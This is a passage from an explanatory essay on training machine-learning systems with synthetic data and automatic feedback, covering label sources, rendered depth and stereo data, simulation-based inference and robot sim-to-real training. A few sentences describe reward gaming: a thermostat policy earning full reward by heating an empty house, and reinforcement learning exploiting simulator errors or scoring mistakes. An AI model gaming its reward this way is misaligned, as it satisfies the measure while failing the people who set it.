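# Learning without human labels: where synthetic data and automatic feedback work, and why human-labelled data is still needed

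## What a label is and where one can come from

In machine learning, a program learns a skill from examples or from trial and error instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The program is usually a neural network, a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers until the outputs are good enough, so it needs a standard for judging them. For most of the field's history, people supplied that standard by hand, one example at a time. They typed what was in photographs, transcribed recordings, or marked reviews as friendly or hostile. The answer that goes with an example is called its label.

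Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have long looked for other sources of labels. A program that draws an artificial street already contains the exact distance to every wall. The rules of chess determine who won. One language model can grade another's essay. Some of these substitutes work extremely well and others fail badly. The difference depends on what the label is supposed to convey and whether the substitute can convey it, and has little to do with how clever the training method is.

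### Learning from answers

In supervised learning, every training example pairs an input with its label. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026), an essay on what AI implies about human learning, uses the standard example of photographs marked "cat" or "non-cat". Each photograph is an input $x$, and its label $y$ is 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else. The network turns $x$ into an estimate $\hat{y}$ between 0 and 1, and a loss function measures the error, for instance as the squared difference $(\hat{y} - y)^2$.

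Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the network outputs 0.3. The loss is $(0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.49$. The training program computes which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, then makes all those changes. Next time the network might output 0.4, for a loss of 0.36. After many passes over many photographs, the errors become small, and the engineers test the network on new photographs. If it does well on the old ones but badly on the new ones, it has fitted incidental details of its training set instead of learning what cats look like.

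Hard problems need many labelled examples. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the breakthrough in image classification came only after researchers had built ImageNet, a collection of millions of hand-labelled pictures.

The arithmetic is the same whoever produced $y$. Rothschild builds much of the essay on the point that a label has to provide a target against which training can correct a guess, and that an annotator is only one source of such targets. The arithmetic also works the same way when the labels are wrong, so if someone swaps the labels on the cats and the dogs, the loss falls just as smoothly. Engineers use the term "ground truth" for the answers they treat as correct, whether or not those answers are.

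### Learning from rewards

Often nobody can say what the right output is, but it is easy to see whether things turned out well. Reinforcement learning is for these cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At each moment the thermostat reads the temperature and takes an action, turning the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The rule that picks an action for each temperature is called the policy. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, training makes the actions that led to reward more likely, and the policy settles on something like "on below 70, off otherwise".

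No one gave the thermostat the correct action for 65 degrees. A reward scores only the action the policy took, so the policy has to try other actions, including ones that look bad, to find better ones. Rewards can also come late. A chess game produces one result after dozens of moves, and the training method has to work out which moves deserve the credit. In return, the designer has much less work to do, because judging an output is typically easier than producing a full set of good ones, as van Duijn and colleagues observe.

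The terms of reinforcement learning apply directly to a language model. The policy is the network, the action is the reply it writes, and the reward is a number that someone or something assigns to the reply.

### What a label carries

Labels and rewards are, in effect, messages about what is wanted, and they differ in how much information they can carry. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and a score from 1 to 10 at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. By the same calculation, a page of written comments, 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, could in principle carry about 17,600 bits.

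These figures are the most information a label can carry. An annotator who labels photographs by tossing a coin also sends one bit per photograph, but that bit contains no information about the photograph. According to *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026), an extra signal $S$ can help only if $I(X; S \mid D) > 0$, where $X$ is the task as it really is and $D$ is the data already in hand. This means that $S$ must contain information about the task that $D$ lacks. Randomness inside the training program does not provide such information, which is also why a model that trains on its own unfiltered outputs has no reliable way to improve.

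### Where the answer can come from

There are six sources in common use.

| Source | Example of what it supplies | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| A person | "Cat"; "the second reply is better" | A fresh judgement for each example |
| A measuring instrument | A thermometer reading; a laser scanner's distance to a wall | The instrument, and the choice of what to measure |
| A forward model (a known procedure that computes observations from causes) | The depth of every pixel in a rendered image | The scenes and the physics |
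| A checker (a program that decides whether an output is correct) | "This proof is valid"; "these tests pass" | The problems, and often the answers or tests |
| Another AI model | A guessed label for an unmarked photograph; a grade for an essay | The data and instructions that shaped that model |
| The data itself | The next word of a text | The text |

The right-hand column is never empty, but its entries represent very different amounts of work. The most important difference is whether people have to repeat the work for each new example. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods for reasoning models, uses this difference to classify them. A program can compare a model's answer with a stored solution without human help, but if an expert wrote each solution, every new problem needs the expert again. The survey therefore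 counts such training as per-example human supervision, even though the scoring is automatic. By contrast, the rules of a game can be used to score any number of new matches.

Math-Shepherd, one of the survey's examples, is a method for labelling the separate steps of a mathematical argument, which would be tedious for annotators. The program takes the argument up to a given step, has a model finish it many times, and labels the step with the fraction of attempts that reach the known final answer. If six out of eight attempts reach it, the step scores 0.75. The method still needs a single human answer to the problem, even though nobody marks the steps.

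In their survey, Yang and colleagues arrange the field on a ladder. On the bottom rung, people judge each example. One rung up, engineers turn human criteria into a reusable evaluator, such as a reward model, a network trained on people's choices to predict which outputs they would prefer. Higher up, the reward comes from the model's own confidence, from stored references or from events in an environment. Above that, the training process also supplies the tasks. The top rung, where policy, rewards and tasks all develop together, is an idealisation. In one diagram, Yang and colleagues label the middle of the ladder "human-free reward", but they caution in the caption that human influence has not disappeared.

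Data and labels from an automated source are often called "synthetic". Li and colleagues use the word for any training signal that an automated pipeline produces, and they add that it does not mean fake. For example, a rendered depth map can be more accurate than any a person could draw.

### The data as its own source

Every large language model is trained with the kind of label in the last row of the table. For example, a network can learn from the sentence "The kettle has boiled, so I'll make the tea" by predicting the last word from the words before it. The label is "tea", which is already in the text, so nobody has to add it. Every earlier word except the first can serve as a label in the same way, so a text provides almost as many labels as it has words.

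The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next word. If it gave "tea" a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it is 0.69. This is ordinary supervised learning with labels that come from the text itself, and it is usually called self-supervised learning. Rothschild calls the result one of the more startling discoveries of the field, because such a simple exercise produces systems that translate, summarise and converse. Image generators are trained in a similar way. Engineers add a known amount of random noise to a picture and train a network to predict the noise, which they can use as the label because they added it themselves.

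All of this happens without annotators, but it still depends on people, because "tea" is the right answer only because somebody wrote "tea". The network learns from what a great many people have written. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include web pages, licensed collections, physical texts that the company acquired, and conversations from users who allowed it. The company also used AI-generated text, but as an addition to the human writing.

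A label from the data can be accurate and still be for the wrong task. Lambert gives the example of a model that has had only next-word training. Asked "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in text. That is a reasonable prediction, but the person asking wanted "Paris", and getting the model to answer the question instead of continuing the list takes a different kind of information.

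### Four things that people contribute

"Human data" covers at least four kinds of contribution. Raw data is what people produce for their own reasons, such as articles, photographs and computer code. Labels are answers that people attach to examples for training. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, such as steering a robot arm or writing an example reply to a customer. Design is people's decisions about what the reward measures or how the simulator behaves.

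InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training method ChatGPT inherited, used all four: raw data, demonstrations, labels and design. By Lambert's account, it began as a network trained on web text, which is raw data. It was then trained on demonstrations, roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good replies, mostly written by people. People also compared alternative replies to some 33,000 prompts, and their preferences are labels. OpenAI used these labels to train a reward model, which scored the system's replies in place of people while the system trained on about 31,000 further prompts. The design included choices such as how heavily to penalise the system for drifting from its starting point.

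Two years later, the research institute Ai2 trained its open model Tülu 3 on about a million instruction examples, most of them written by other AI models, and about a million preference pairs. A final stage used some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. People wrote a smaller share of the replies than they had for InstructGPT, but the models that wrote the rest had learned from human text and human preferences.

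Labels and demonstrations overlap somewhat, because each action in a demonstration can be treated as a label for the situation in which the person took it. But the two convey different information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) examines how far each kind of feedback narrows down what a person might want. Demonstrations do better when there are few examples, since each one contains a lot of detail. With unlimited examples, comparisons do better because they can rank everything a policy might do, including things no demonstrator would show.

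Design is the human contribution that people most often forget. Somebody chose 70 degrees for the thermostat, and somebody decided that two degrees either way was close enough. In *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, Makrehchi (2025) asks whether computing power could make up for this sort of input. Given a large set of unlabelled photographs and a small labelled set, a computer could try every possible labelling of the large set, train a model on each, and keep whichever gives the fewest errors on the small set. The number of labellings grows very quickly (thirty photographs with two classes already allow more than a billion). Even a very fast machine would still need the small set to compare the labellings, and someone to have decided that the classes are "cat" and "non-cat". Makrehchi concludes that generative models can multiply a small core of human labels, but that the core, or something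 of equal quality, has to exist.

Distinguishing between these four makes many claims clearer. A robot that learned to walk entirely in simulation may have used no labels or demonstrations but a great deal of design. A language model trained only to predict the next word has also used no labels, but it has used more human writing than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes.

### A question that can be tested

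Whether a behaviour needs human labels depends on whether something other than a person can supply the right answer, and on whether that answer agrees with what people want.

Most technical discussion concerns the first half. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that a task is easy to train for in proportion to how easy it is to verify. This is a good rule of thumb for what AI will learn soonest, but it assumes that the property one can verify is the property one cares about. In the thermostat example, the thermometer may be flawless, and the policy can still get full reward by heating an empty house all winter. Likewise, in the France example, the next word in the text is beyond dispute, but it is not what the user asked for.

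An instrument can check a depth map fully, because the true distance is all that anyone wants from it. No instrument or proof checker can determine whether a letter of condolence is good, because that depends on how people receive it.

Both halves can be tested. For the first, engineers can count the source's mistakes on cases where they know the truth independently. For the second, they have to show people a sample of the high-scoring outputs and ask whether these are what they wanted. They should ask both before and after training, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because of errors in the scoring. Even a system that learned without human labels therefore needs some human judgements to establish that it learned the right thing. Frontier companies still pay for both kinds of judgement. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude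 Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists three jobs for the company's crowd workers: choosing between outputs, evaluating safety, and trying to make the models misbehave.

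## Data generated from a known model: rendered images and simulated measurements

A depth map gives the distance from the camera to the surface visible at each pixel of a picture. A graphics program computes one whenever it renders a scene, because it has to find the nearest surface behind each pixel before it can colour that pixel. The renderer is a forward model, which goes from causes to observations, and physicists and graphics engineers have spent decades building good ones. Recovering the distances from the picture is much harder, but a network can learn to do it from rendered pictures and their depth maps.

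### The recipe

The method has four steps.

1. A program samples a cause $z$. For a street scene, $z$ lists the shape and position of every wall and car, the materials, the lighting and the place where the camera stands.
2. The forward model computes the observation $x = g(z)$, which in this case is a rendered image. Often $g$ also adds random noise, to imitate a real camera.
3. The program reads the label $y$ off $z$. If the label is a depth map, it measures the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel.
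4. Engineers repeat this thousands or millions of times and train a network to predict $y$ from $x$, by ordinary supervised learning.

The label exists before the image is rendered, so nobody can mislabel the image. People still have to model the cars and write the renderer, but only once for the whole dataset.

### Why this is Bayesian inversion

Different causes can produce the same observation. A car 20 metres away covers the same pixels as a perfect one-tenth scale model 2 metres away, so no network can tell from the picture which one it shows. It can only learn how often each cause produced such a picture in its training data.

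Suppose the network gives a probability $q(z \mid x)$ to each possible cause, and the loss is $-\log q(z \mid x)$, the same loss that language models use for the next word. Averaged over the simulated pairs, this loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z,x)}\left[-\log q(z \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,q(z \mid x)\big)\right] + \text{constant}$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The constant does not depend on the network. Lowering the loss therefore pushes $q$ towards the true distribution of causes given the observation, which Bayes' rule gives as

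$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{p(x)}.$$

On the right, $p(x \mid z)$ is the forward model, and the prior $p(z)$ is how often the program samples each cause. Calculating the right-hand side usually takes far too much computation, so the network approximates it from examples.

The formula also shows that the network's answers depend on how often each cause appears in the simulated scenes. Suppose that 99 in 100 of the ambiguous objects in those scenes are real cars 20 metres away and one is a model 2 metres away. A well-trained network then gives 20 metres a probability of 0.99. If engineers instead train it with squared error to output a single distance, it gives the average, $0.99 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 2 = 19.82$ metres, where there is never an object. In a toy shop, either network would be wrong nearly every time, even with a flawless renderer and exact labels. Good answers require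 both a forward model that matches how real observations arise and sampled causes that match those in the real world.

Engineers who do not know how often different conditions occur in reality can simulate a wider range than they expect to occur, if they accept less precise answers. Domain randomisation, a standard technique in robotics, is a deliberate use of this idea.

### A case from astronomy

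Scientists call the same method simulation-based inference. Gravitational waves are a good example because the forward model is well understood. Given the masses and spins of two merging black holes, their distance and the orientation of their orbit, general relativity predicts the signal that reaches detectors on Earth. Astronomers want to do the reverse and infer these values from the signal. Traditional software proposes a set of values, computes the predicted signal and compares it with the recording, and it repeats this a very large number of times for each event.

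Dax, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Real-Time Gravitational Wave Science with Neural Posterior Estimation*, trained a network on simulated signals with added detector noise, then ran it on eight real events. Its probability distributions closely matched those from the standard software, and the time per event fell from about a day to a minute or less. Detector noise changes from one event to the next, so the network also received an estimate of the noise around the time of each event. This directly addresses the first condition, since a network trained on last year's noise would be inverting the wrong forward model.

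No annotator could have labelled these events, because no one can measure the black holes' masses directly. For the same reason, the comparison with the standard software tests only the inversion. Both methods rely on the same theory of the signal a merger produces, so if the theory were wrong, they would agree on a wrong answer. Astronomers do make the prior explicit by writing down which masses and distances they consider plausible. In computer vision, the prior is implicit in an artist's library of furniture and trees, where it is much easier to overlook.

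### Depth from two cameras

Stereo matching is the vision problem in which simulated labels have gone furthest. Two cameras side by side photograph the same scene, and a nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. The shift, measured in pixels, is called the disparity. With focal length $f$ (in pixels) and a distance $B$ between the cameras, the depth is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

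With $f = 1{,}000$ pixels, $B = 0.1$ metres and a disparity of $d = 20$ pixels, the depth is 5 metres. Underestimating the disparity by one pixel, at 19, gives a depth of 5.26 metres. The same error matters far more for distant objects. At 50 metres the disparity is only 2 pixels, so estimating it as 1 pixel doubles the estimated depth to 100 metres.

Useful labels must therefore be accurate to a fraction of a pixel across the whole image. A modest image of 960 by 540 pixels needs a label for each of its 518,400 pixels. At one second per label, an annotator would have to work for six days without a break. The annotator also could not locate a point on a blank wall to within half a pixel. A renderer has both camera positions and all the surfaces, so it can calculate every disparity from the formula.

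In *WAFT-Stereo*, Wang and Deng (2026) trained a stereo network on about 7.7 million rendered pairs from a dozen existing collections. The network first sorts each pixel's disparity into one of 40 coarse bins. It then repeatedly uses its current estimate to shift the right-hand image's features onto the left-hand image's, and corrects the estimate based on how well they line up. On ETH3D, a public benchmark of real scenes, the disparity estimates were off by more than half a pixel for 0.89% of pixels. The best rival that had also trained on real data, S2M2-XL, scored 0.93%. FoundationStereo, the strongest earlier system tested without training on the benchmark's own examples, scored 2.31%. Its training data was synthetic apart from one real collection.

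The lead over S2M2-XL is small, and it reverses at a looser threshold. WAFT-Stereo was off by more than one pixel on 0.28% of pixels, against 0.22% for S2M2-XL. Still, the result shows that a network can reach the top of a real benchmark without real disparity labels. The phrase "trained exclusively on synthetic data" is true only of the stereo labels, because the network's image encoder, which turns pixels into features, came from an earlier depth model trained on tens of millions of ordinary photographs. Wang and Deng kept the encoder's weights frozen apart from small added adapters.

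On KITTI-2015, a benchmark of street scenes filmed from a car, real labels still made a large difference. The network trained only on synthetic data had disparity errors of more than 3 pixels and more than 5% of the true value at 2.88% of pixels. Brief further training on KITTI's own examples reduced this to 1.28%. Earlier researchers had noticed strong peculiarities in this dataset, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning those peculiarities rather than from better stereo vision, but these results don't show how much.

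The variety of the scenes matters at least as much as the exactness of the labels. Wang and Deng trained a small version of the network on SceneFlow alone, a popular synthetic set of 35,000 pairs whose labels are as exact as any others. Its estimates were off by more than one pixel at 71% of the pixels in ETH3D's training scenes, compared with 0.86% when the same network was trained on the full mixture. The architecture also affects how much a narrow training set reduces accuracy, since a different design, BridgeDepth, had an error rate of only 1.21% when trained on SceneFlow alone.

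### Rendered people

Realistic images of people are harder to generate because skin, hair and cloth are difficult to render and viewers readily notice mistakes. For *DAViD*, Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025) rendered 300,000 images at Microsoft, split equally between faces, upper bodies and full bodies. The generator combines body and face shapes, including a library of 3,572 scans, with poses from motion recordings, 548 hairstyles of at least 100,000 strands each, 36 pairs of glasses and 50 tops. Rendering took 72 hours on 300 machines with old graphics cards, which they equate to two weeks on one modern machine with four graphics cards.

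They trained networks on these images to estimate relative depth, estimate surface normals (the direction the surface faces at each pixel) and separate the person from the background. They compared the depth and surface-normal networks with Sapiens-2B, a much larger model from Meta. Meta had pretrained it on 300 million real images, for 18 days on 1,024 processors, before fine-tuning it on 500,000 synthetic ones.

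| | DAViD, large version | Sapiens-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.34 billion | 2.16 billion |
| Computation per image (billions of operations) | 663 | 8,709 |
| Depth: average relative error | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Depth: root-mean-square error | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| Surface normals: mean error on full bodies | 14.6° | 11.5° |

DAViD and Sapiens are about equally accurate at estimating depth. DAViD did better on faces and on pairs of people interacting, and Sapiens did better on single upper and full bodies. Sapiens was clearly more accurate on surface normals, so the abstract's claim of "no loss in accuracy" is somewhat overstated. But DAViD needs about a thirteenth of the computation per image, and training one Sapiens-2B takes as much computation as training roughly 800 DAViD models.

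Both systems learned depth from synthetic labels, so the comparison is between a huge amount of pretraining on real images and a more careful generator. In a smaller experiment, Saleh and colleagues isolated the effect of the generator by training the same network on similar numbers of images rendered from two libraries of scanned people. On Goliath, a test set of real captures, the depth error was 0.495 with one library and 0.278 with the other, compared with 0.253 with their own images. Scans blur hair and fuse fingers together, and a network trained on them learns to reproduce these errors.

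### Depth from one photograph

A single photograph has no disparity to measure, so a network has to rely on perspective, shading and the usual sizes of objects. Until recently, most depth models learned from real photographs with measured labels. *Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) replaced all of these labels with rendered ones because the measurements were poor. Depth sensors fail on glass because their signal passes through it or bounces off. Software that infers depth from stereo pairs fails on blank or repetitive surfaces, and software that reconstructs a scene from many photographs fails when something moves. Even where the measured depth is roughly right, it blurs fine details such as chair legs and leaves.

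Their training had three stages.

1. They trained a large network, the teacher, on 595,000 synthetic images and nothing else.
2. The teacher estimated a depth map for each of 62 million unlabelled real photographs. A label that a trained model assigns in this way is called a pseudo-label.
3. They trained smaller networks, the students, on the pseudo-labelled photographs only. For each photograph, the training program ignored the tenth of the image where student and teacher disagreed most, since the pseudo-label was likeliest to be wrong there.

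The benefit is clearest on glass and mirrors. In a 2024 challenge on transparent and reflective surfaces, MiDaS, an older model trained on real labels, put 25.9% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The first Depth Anything, also trained on real labels, reached 53.5%, and version 2 reached 83.6% without training on the challenge's data. Adding real images with measured labels to the teacher's training set erased the fine detail in its output, even when they made up only 5% of the set.

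The second and third stages bring in real photographs, with crowds, weather and clutter that no artist had modelled and that more rendering could not easily supply. This outside information distinguishes the method from training a language model on its own outputs. On a new test of real and artificial pictures, the smallest student correctly judged which of two points was closer in 89.8% of cases when trained directly on the synthetic images, and in 95.3% when trained on the pseudo-labelled photographs instead. Adding the synthetic images back lowered this slightly, to 94.1%. The teacher's labels can also be more useful for training than the ones that came with a real dataset. A network trained on photographs from the DIML collection scored 80.2% with the original labels and 89.7% with the teacher's.

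In *Depth Anything 3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) still trained the teacher purely on synthetic data, but used twenty datasets instead of five. They also kept the pseudo-labelled photographs. But their main model takes any number of views of a scene and also works out where the cameras were, and they found real recordings crucial for this. Those recordings come with depth measurements that are patchy but correct in overall scale. The teacher's depth maps have fine detail but no units, so Lin and colleagues find the scale $s$ and shift $t$ that best fit the teacher's map $\tilde{D}$ to the measurements $D$, and train on $s\tilde{D} + t$.

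In a made-up example, the teacher puts four points at depths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. The sensor reads 2.1, 4.1 and 6.1 metres for the first three. The fourth is on a window pane, and the sensor reads 15 metres because it measures the wall far behind the glass. The first three readings fit $s = 2$ and $t = 0.1$ exactly, so the fitting procedure discards the fourth as an outlier and converts the teacher's 4 units to a depth of 8.1 metres for the window.

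*OptiGeo* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to glass, for robots. The researchers trained a teacher model on synthetic scenes, used it to repair the labels of real images, and added 7,000 rendered frames, including tabletop scenes crowded with cups and wineglasses. The resulting network is small enough to run on a four-legged robot. In three test scenes with transparent obstacles, with 20 attempts in each, the robot reached its goal 10% of the time using its depth sensor and 78.3% of the time using the network. The sensor is a weak baseline because it works poorly on glass. On a benchmark of real transparent objects, the network beat other recent depth models by less than one percentage point. Liu and colleagues warn that it may still fail at large glass doors and windows, where the image contains few clues.

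### When the images or the scenes do not match

The most common failure concerns appearance. Rendered images are too clean in colour and too tidy in layout, and a network can come to depend on this. Before choosing their teacher model, Yang and colleagues trained depth networks on synthetic images, using several families of pretrained encoder, and tested them on real photographs. Only the largest version of DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on 142 million unlabelled real images, gave satisfactory results. They also compared somewhat smaller encoders, all the same size, on KITTI's street scenes. With DINOv2, the estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 93.7% of pixels, compared with 65.0% for SynCLR, which was pretrained on AI-generated pictures. The encoders differ in other ways too, so real images may not account for the whole gap. Still, the result is consistent with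 WAFT-Stereo, where unlabelled real images made synthetic labels usable.

How to mix synthetic images with real photographs remains an open question. Xia, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *D³-Predictor*, argue that training only on synthetic images leaves a gap. They trained their depth model on about 15,000 synthetic images and about 15,000 real photographs with pseudo-labels from another model. But Depth Anything V2's student models, at least the smaller ones, did slightly better without the synthetic images. Xia and colleagues used pseudo-labels only for depth, because the existing models for their other tasks were too unreliable on everyday photographs to serve as teachers.

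A better renderer does not help with things that are absent from the scenes. Depth Anything V2's teacher sometimes placed clouds much too near or gave a person's head a depth that did not fit the body, and its synthetic datasets contained few kinds of sky and hardly any people. DAViD makes similar errors, and can mistake a tattoo or a printed pattern for a bump in the surface. When an adult holds a baby, it places the adult's hand much too far in front of the baby's face. As with the toy car, the network has learned the usual sizes of things, and here the hand is unusually large relative to the face.

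Adding a few thousand frames of the missing scenes may be enough to fill a known gap, such as wineglasses. Yang and colleagues consider this hopeless as a general policy, because nobody can build a graphics engine for every situation in the world. The sky is a further problem because it has no surface whose distance the program could record. Lin and colleagues have their teacher model mark it as a separate region.

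### When the label follows a human convention

A renderer can compute labels exactly, but a person may still have to decide what a label should mean. When a pixel falls on a pair of glasses, its depth could be the distance to the lens or to the eye behind it, and the renderer can produce either. Saleh and colleagues chose the eye for the models they present, and note that other applications may want the lens. They made a similar choice for hair. Their program could compute the direction of each strand exactly, but the result looked like noise, so they replaced it with the direction of a smooth surface wrapped around the hairstyle. The forward model then applied these decisions to 300,000 images.

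Generated training data works less well when the generator's labelling convention differs from the one that users or testers have in mind. DAViD's background-removal network did well on two test sets but less well on P3M, a set of real portraits whose makers decided for themselves which people count as the main subjects and whether a held object belongs to the foreground. Trained on rendered images alone, the network had an error of 14.83 on one half of P3M, while a network of the same design trained on P3M's own labelled examples scored 12.30. When Saleh and colleagues fine-tuned the first network on P3M, its error fell to 9.12. The network had gained most of its skill from rendered images, but it needed people's labels to learn what P3M counts as foreground.

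In an earlier Microsoft project, *Fake It Till You Make It*, Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021) trained networks on rendered faces to divide a face into parts and to locate landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. Their generator and human annotators put the edge of the nose in slightly different places. Neither is wrong, because a nose has no sharp edge, but a benchmark built from the annotators' choices counts every difference as an error. The team therefore added a step called label adaptation. They ran the trained network on real photographs that people had labelled, and trained a second, small network to convert its outputs into the annotators' style. The main network was trained only on rendered faces, but the second one needed human labels because the annotators' habits are recorded nowhere else.

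*SynthSeg* (Billot, Greve and colleagues, 2023) trains a network designed to outline brain structures in a scan from any machine at any setting. Its generator starts from a map that assigns every point of a brain to a structure, such as the hippocampus, so a convention for dividing the brain into structures is built in from the start. The generator bends the map at random, gives each structure a random brightness, and adds blur and noise. The result is an artificial scan, often one that no real machine would make, and the network learns to recover the map from it. Because each structure's brightness varies at random in training, the network has to rely on shape and position, and it works on types of scan that it was not trained on.

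No one has to label new scans when a hospital changes its equipment, which saves a lot of work. But the maps still originate with anatomists. Experts drew some by hand, and software trained on earlier hand-drawn examples produced others. In the recipe's notation, $g$ is synthetic, but $z$ originates with people. If the anatomists had drawn the border of the hippocampus a millimetre further out, every artificial scan would have had that border as its exact label.

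### Testing against the real world

A network trained on simulated data needs to be tested on real data, but accurate test data is scarce for the same reason that accurate training labels are. Depth Anything V2 scored about the same as its predecessor on the standard benchmarks, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to the benchmarks themselves. In one popular indoor set, the recorded depths of mirrors and thin objects are wrong, so a model that predicts them correctly scores lower. Saleh and colleagues found a similar problem when they blurred their network's predicted surface normals. The scores rose slightly because the reference data lacked the wrinkles that the network had captured.

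To get a cleaner test, Yang and colleagues used human labels to build DA-2K, which has about 1,000 pictures and 2,000 pairs of points. Each label records only which point in a pair is closer. People can usually judge this at a glance, but they cannot state distances in metres for half a million pixels. The pictures cover eight situations, including underwater scenes, aerial views, glass, and paintings.

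To save annotators' time, in most cases a program picked two points and four depth models predicted which was closer. A pair went to a person only if the predictions differed. This would miss cases in which all four models made the same mistake, so the team also searched the pictures by hand for difficult pairs. Annotators could skip anything ambiguous, and two more people checked every answer. The large version of Depth Anything V2 got 97.1% of the pairs right, against 88.5% for its predecessor and 86.8% for Marigold, another model that had learned depth from synthetic images. Independent confirmation would be useful, because the same team built the model and the test, and the model was one of the four used to select pairs. The test also doesn't check estimates of how far apart two points are, which a robot or a surveyor would need.

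## Robots trained in physics simulators

A renderer can draw a cup on a table, but it cannot work out what happens when a robot closes its fingers too early and knocks the cup over. For that, engineers use a physics simulator, a program that stores the position, speed and mass of every object in a scene. Given the robot's motor commands, it computes where everything will be a few milliseconds later, then does the same for the next few milliseconds, and so on. In symbols,

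$$s_{t+1} = f_\xi(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the scene at time $t$, $a_t$ is the robot's action, and $\xi$ stands for settings such as friction and weight.

Because the simulator computes the consequences of actions, a policy can practise in it by reinforcement learning. A short program calculates the reward from the new state, such as the height of a cup above the table, so nobody has to judge the result. Falls do no damage, and many copies of the simulation can run at once. In *VIRAL*, a project led by the chip company NVIDIA, Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025) ran 32,768 simulated humanoid robots in parallel to train one policy that carries objects between tables.

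### Matching the simulator to the robot

A policy that works in simulation may fail on a real machine, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, trace this gap to idealised simulators that leave out details such as friction, air resistance and sensor delays. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because it also strengthens behaviour that works only by exploiting an error in the simulated physics.

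One remedy is domain randomisation. Before each practice attempt, the program draws new settings $\xi$ at random from a range $p(\xi)$ that the engineers have chosen. Training then looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ with the highest average reward over all these settings:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\, f_\xi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]\right]$$

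The inner part is the total reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$ in one version of the simulated world. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

Suppose a walking robot can take long or short strides. Long strides earn 100 points on a rough floor and none on a slippery one, where the robot falls. Short strides earn 80 on either. If the simulator has only rough floors, training settles on long strides. If half the floors are slippery, long strides average 50 points and short ones 80, so training settles on short strides. The robot then earns 20 fewer points on each rough floor but stays upright on the slippery ones. A policy with a memory can do better by shortening its stride only after it detects the first slip.

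Liu and David distinguish randomising the physics from randomising the appearance. OpenAI's early work on a robot hand varied the sizes, masses and friction of objects. Appearance matters just as much for a robot that relies on cameras. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a humanoid called DoorMan to open doors. It succeeded on 5% to 20% of attempts, depending on the type of door, when trained without visual variation, and on 81% to 86% when trained with random textures on every surface and random lighting.

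Very wide ranges make the task harder to learn, so engineers narrow them where they can measure the real machine. This is system identification, which in a simple form means choosing the settings that make the simulated movement match the recorded one:

$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_\xi \sum_t \left\| q_t^{\text{real}} - q_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi) \right\|^2$$

$q_t$ lists the angles of the robot's joints at time $t$. The VIRAL team needed this for the robot's three-fingered hands, whose heavily geared motors behaved quite differently in the simulator. They commanded the real hand to close and open, replayed the same commands in simulation, and adjusted the fingers' stiffness, damping and inertia until the simulated movement matched the real one. The labels come from the sensors in the robot's joints.

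### A teacher that knows everything and a student with a camera

A simulator contains the exact position of a cup, but a real robot has to work it out from camera images. Rendering images makes a simulator at least ten times slower, so many teams split the training into two stages instead of using images from the start.

They first train a teacher policy by reinforcement learning, giving it the simulator's full state. They then train a student policy that receives only camera images and the readings of the robot's own sensors, and penalise it for departing from the teacher's action:

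$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s_t) - \pi_{\text{student}}(o_t) \right\|^2\right]$$

The second stage is ordinary supervised learning. The input is what the robot can observe, $o_t$, and the label is the action the teacher would take in the same situation. The teacher can label any moment of any attempt.

The teacher makes almost no mistakes, so a student trained only on the teacher's attempts has no examples of what to do after a small error of its own. The usual solution, called DAgger, is to let the student control the robot while the teacher labels each situation with the right action. For VIRAL, the teacher controlled half of the simulated robots and the student controlled the other half. Training on the teacher's attempts alone reduced the loss faster but produced a brittle policy that could not correct its own mistakes.

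The student also copies habits that make sense only for the teacher. DoorMan's teacher received the door handle's position directly, so it didn't need to keep the handle in view. The team therefore added a third stage, in which the student practised by itself and was rewarded mainly for getting through the door. It learned to keep the handle in view, which the teacher had never shown it.

### Why walking is easier than handling things

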